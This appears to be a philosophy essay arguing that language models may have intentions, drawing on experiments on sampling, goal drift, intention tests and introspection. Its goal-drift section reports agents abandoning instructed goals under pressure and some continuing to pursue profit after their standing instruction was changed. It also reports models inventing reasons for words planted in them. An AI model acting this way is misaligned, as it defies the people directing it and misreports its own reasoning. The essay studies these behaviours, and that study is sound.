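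Even if all five steps are right, models could still have intentions. A toddler can be settled on getting the biscuit tin down from the shelf, and drag a chair over to do it, before anyone would hold her morally responsible. Keshet's "commitment" also requires more than the commitment in Bratman's planning theory. Anyone using the argument against machine intentions has to show that Bratman's weaker kind of commitment needs ownership too.

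Keshet's reply to functionalists is weak. Keshet argues that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it, but functionalists also require inner states that interact in the right way. The experiments on rhymes, tools and preferences were meant to test whether models have such states.

Keshet's account of training, in which models learn only from existing text and sampling is added afterwards, also covers only the basic stage. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely, so the model's own samples help to shape it.

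### What a model means by "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach a related conclusion about language in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that what models write has no literal meaning because models lack the intentions that meaning requires.

Their main example is Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She could mean the animal or a cricket bat. Suppose she believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be saying so. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to fix what she said even when every listener understands it differently. Pronouns work the same way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" could be either woman, and grammar doesn't settle which.

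One could reply that such cases are exceptions, because most words have a fixed meaning in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and that even which conventions a speaker is using depends on her intentions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. They allow that a speaker can sometimes borrow a meaning from someone else, as when Sita repeats a remark about a bat without knowing which kind the first speaker meant, but they think this is rare.

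All of this supports the premise that meaning requires intentions. A philosopher who thinks models have intentions could accept that premise and conclude that their output is meaningful. So the case against models depends on the other premise, that they lack the required intentions. When the paper first states the argument, it gives two reasons for this premise: models that learn only from text have no information about the things words refer to, and the way they are trained and process information leaves no room for the right attitudes.

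The first of these grounds concerns intentions to refer to things in the world. It is weaker against an intention to end a line with a rhyme or to call a tool, because models do deal with rhymes and tools. Even for "bat", researchers could check whether a model's internal activity differs between the two senses when it writes the word, and whether swapping one pattern of activity for the other changes how the story continues. If the swap did change the story, something in the model would have determined which sense the word had, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that it was an intention to refer to bats.

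### Random, unreasoned or unowned

People who say that a model "only samples" may mean that its outcome is random, that it doesn't pick the outcome for a reason, or that the outcome isn't its own. A system can have one of these faults without the others. If Ana tosses a coin to choose between two equally good bookshops, the outcome is random, but she goes for a reason and the trip is her own. A program that always picks the highest-scoring option isn't random, but may still have no reason for what it does. A man who compulsively washes his hands to get rid of germs acts for a reason, but he may insist that the urge isn't really his.

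Randomness matters least to Keshet's argument. Keshet says that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism, and the paper's list of sampling methods includes always taking the most probable token, which involves no randomness. If the argument works, it also works against a model that chooses tokens this way. Noise also seems to help decide when people make spontaneous movements, and few would conclude from this that people never act intentionally.

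### A draw that binds what follows

What happens after the draw matters more than the draw. Five separate draws at 0.67 would all pick Ana's bus only about one time in seven. But a language model's draws aren't separate, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that once the model has written "bus", each later draw has a 0.99 chance of sticking with it. The chance of five buses in a row is then

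0.67 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.64.

If the same holds for the other options, the next four draws will agree with the first 96 per cent of the time, whichever option comes up first. The first draw is as random as before, but the plan is much steadier. Ana's coin toss works like this if she then sets off for the chosen shop instead of tossing again at every corner.

Measurements suggest that real models have even less left to chance. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about their next token, using entropy:

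*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

The sum runs over all the options, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin has 0.69. Ana's three options, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, have an entropy of 0.83. When a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote its own replies in a chat, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, which with only two options would mean a probability of about 0.997 for one of them. When the same model read ordinary web pages, the median was 1.74 nats.

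Much of the choosing may happen before the model samples the first word of its reply. G. and Lindsey gave the model open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why the model finds that food interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each. The replies ranged over many topics before the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but clustered on far fewer afterwards in all eight subjects tested.

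A narrow range of answers could come from a strong habit, without the model storing a choice and using it later. So the researchers also forced the reply to begin with a topic they had picked, such as "Haggis is". The assistant model was then less certain about the words that followed than when someone had asked it about haggis directly, as one would expect if it had already picked another food and the forced words conflicted with that choice. The version without the extra training became more certain, presumably because the forced opening narrowed down a wide-open question.

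Decisions about actions take longer to settle. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a 2026 paper, tracks which of four actions an agent prefers as it reasons in writing. The preference changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of the reasoning. Even when the agent's confidence in an action was above 0.9, it had an 8.9 per cent chance of later switching at least once. The share of its sentences that described the situation fell from 68 per cent before the preference settled to 29 per cent afterwards, while words to do with checking became nearly four times as common. This looks a good deal like someone making up her mind and then going over the plan. But "settled" here means only that the preference didn't change again before the reasoning ended, and nobody was giving the agent reasons to change it.

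*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compares a prompt telling agents to commit with filler text of the same length. Agents given the commitment prompt behaved less variably than agents given the filler, but the difference from agents given no extra text was not statistically reliable. There was no evidence that the commitment prompt made agents more accurate.

A model can produce very steady output while several candidates are still active inside it, which is why Williams found so little evidence of commitment inside models. If the text already written keeps such a model on course, it will do so just as firmly when the course is bad.

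### Holding a goal over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how long agents keep to a goal under pressure to abandon it. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had a standing instruction, for example to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over the simulated quarters, it received news of rivals making more money and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but none of these included an instruction to change its goal.

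The researchers measured drift by comparing each run under pressure with a run without it. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.2. When the instruction only stated the goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for making profits. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every model. With that addition, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, though every model drifted to some degree.

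Newer models do much better on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had other models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 rounds, giving them its record of trades in place of their own. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to their goal before, continued to drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal they had been given.

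So the dependence on earlier text that makes a model stick to a randomly sampled choice can also make it stick to somebody else's mistake. Arike and colleagues had already found that goal drift accompanied a growing tendency to copy patterns as the context got longer. An agent that keeps buying polluting stocks because the last thirty entries in its context record such purchases is consistent, but it isn't sticking to its goal.

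An agent's intentions can also be too stable. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profits for 15 rounds, then changed the standing instruction to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning kept pursuing profits, but Claude usually switched when it reasoned in writing. Bratman's planner would have reconsidered, because a new instruction is about the best possible reason to do so for an agent whose goals come from its instructions.

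These agents had their goal in front of them at every step, whereas Ana has to keep her intention through an afternoon of other work and remember it when she needs it. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested it by giving eight models a simulated week of activities, during which they also had to carry out postponed tasks at a certain time or when a certain event occurred. The best agent, using GPT-5.4, scored 65.1 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and tasks done when they weren't due. No single strategy for improving the score worked best for every model. A person with the best agent's score would still have intended to do the tasks she missed.

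### Acting for a reason

The complaint that a model doesn't choose for a reason needs some account of what choosing for a reason is. Francis Rhys Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer one that researchers can test. They define the intention *with* which an agent acts, as when Ana takes the bus with the intention of seeing her brother. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome some other way would remove the point of the act. For an act *a* and an alternative *a*′, the main condition is

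value of *a* ≤ value of *a*′ with the outcome guaranteed.

Suppose Ana values seeing her brother at 5, and the money and trouble of taking the bus together at -1. Her journey also makes the bus slightly heavier, a side effect she doesn't care about.

| What is guaranteed | Value of taking the bus | Value of staying put with the guarantee | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 | |
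| She sees her brother | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| The bus is heavier | 4 | 0 | No |

She intended to see her brother, because she would drop the journey if he were certain to turn up at her office. She would still go if someone else were going to weigh down the bus, so she did not intend that effect. The definition treats harmful side effects the same way. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway.

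Many acts have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 3, and that helping people, looking generous and saving tax are worth 2 each. Giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 2, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 4, so she wouldn't. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would make the act no longer worthwhile. This definition includes all three benefits but excludes the charity newsletter she also starts to receive, which belongs to no such set.

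The definition allows an act to be random and still have a reason. Its formal version lets a private random number help determine what an agent does. If Ana tosses a coin to decide whether to take the bus or the train to see her brother, and would take neither if he were coming to her, then she intends to see him whichever way the coin falls.

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to machines, whose values nobody can simply look up, by checking whether the agent changes its behaviour when they fix an outcome. They prove that this test gives the same results as the original definition for an agent that always does what is best according to its own values, whatever the situation, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

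Some of their cases come from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin. An agent trained only with the coin at the far end ran past the coin when researchers put it in the agent's way, so the agent didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with the coin in many places stopped for it.

They also tried prompts on GPT-4:

- A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was coming, it advised the aspirin. This suggests that getting him medical help was what it had intended.
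- With instructions to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user said "banana" unprompted, it stopped hinting. When he said "apple", it carried on.
- When it learned that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first, then moved on once he had said it.

The last case comes close to what reading (b) requires, since the model pursued a means because of information in the prompt about reaching its end. It also resembles the search for means that Bratman expects of someone with a plan.

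The test also had trouble with another prompt. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it, naming the explosive in English. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was. Ward and colleagues consider this explanation, and also the possibility that the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In a conversation, one can guarantee an outcome only by saying something, which may change other things too.

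The formal definition also covers only one decision at a time, so it leaves out Ana's plan during the afternoon. The GPT-4 results are single demonstrations and don't give success rates. The definition also assumes that the agent chose the act. Davidson's climber, whose hands loosen from nerves, would meet the definition if the loosening counted as his choice.

Keshet would not accept any of this as acting for reasons, because the agent must recognise a reason *as* a reason. This requirement is close to the guidance condition, which leads to a regress unless at some point the agent simply responds to what counts in favour of an act. The banana game tests for that kind of response, and GPT-4 showed it in this small sample.

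### Disowning a word

Keshet finds no evidence that models attribute their actions to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Anthropic paper on Claude models, reports an experiment that bears directly on this.

1. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind.
2. They didn't let it answer, and put an unrelated word in its mouth, such as "bread".
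3. They asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. It typically said it was an accident.
4. They ran the conversation again, and this time they planted the internal state for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced word.
5. Asked the same question, the model now often said it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had occurred to it.

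The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Planting the state that matched the forced word made denials less common, most of all in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but planting a state for a different word did not. Planting the matching state only after the forced word had no similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its activity before the word appeared, and not only on how odd "bread" looked beside the sentence. The effect occurred only in a certain range of layers, and in some models it was small.

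G. and Lindsey found the same kind of dependence in the Llama model, with clearer numbers. They asked it to think of a food, forced it to begin a reply about haggis, and then asked whether someone had written its opening for it. Across five subjects, the probability of yes was between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced what the model had stored while reading the open request with what it stores when asked to describe haggis. The probability of yes fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had produced the opening itself, swapping in a stored request for a different topic made it wrongly report interference. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, for at least one timing of the swap.

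The swap worked even when it was made after the reply was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its words with a stored topic only when asked, which is less than a continuous sense of "I am doing this". People in the choice-blindness experiments who explain a choice they never made also seem to work out what they meant afterwards.

G. and Lindsey also found a more constant signal, which they think works by a different mechanism. Each of five large models they tested predicted what came next with more certainty when processing its own replies than when processing any other model's. The effect was strongest for text in the assistant's role, and was missing in the smallest models and in a model that hadn't yet had assistant training. This is some evidence against the claim that a model processes its own output no differently from anyone else's,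 though it may mean little more than that a model's own phrasing is easier for it to predict.

Other researchers doubt that any of this is introspection. They have mostly criticised a companion experiment, in which Anthropic told the model that someone might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the thought in about 20 per cent of trials, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials when none was planted. The 20 per cent figure is sometimes wrongly quoted for the forced words, which were a separate test.

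A forum post on Llama 3.1 405B reports no successes in 400 attempts at the planted-thought test. Lederman and Mahowald did find an effect in large open models, but according to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models can often detect that something is odd without being able to identify what was planted. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reproduces the basic result in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

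Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which ordinary text in the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct change to its internal activity. Four open models often produced reports of a planted thought in this condition too. They seem to detect that something is unusual without representing it as a fact about their own states. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could do the same by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large.

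Their criticism applies only partly to the forced words, which they didn't retest. There, the model's verdict depended on whether the planted state *matched* the word, which a detector of general oddness wouldn't explain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a fairly simple mechanism that might, a circuit that checks how likely the word was given what the model had been about to say. Such a check would detect whether a word fitted the model's earlier state without the model having any thought about that state.

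Whether this is enough for ownership depends on what one takes ownership to require. It separates what the model was going to say from what someone made it say, which is part of what people do when they say "I didn't mean that". Keshet also requires an agent to stand by its actions and answer for them. Researchers could look for that by forcing an agent to book the wrong train for Ana and seeing whether it cancels the booking after disowning it.
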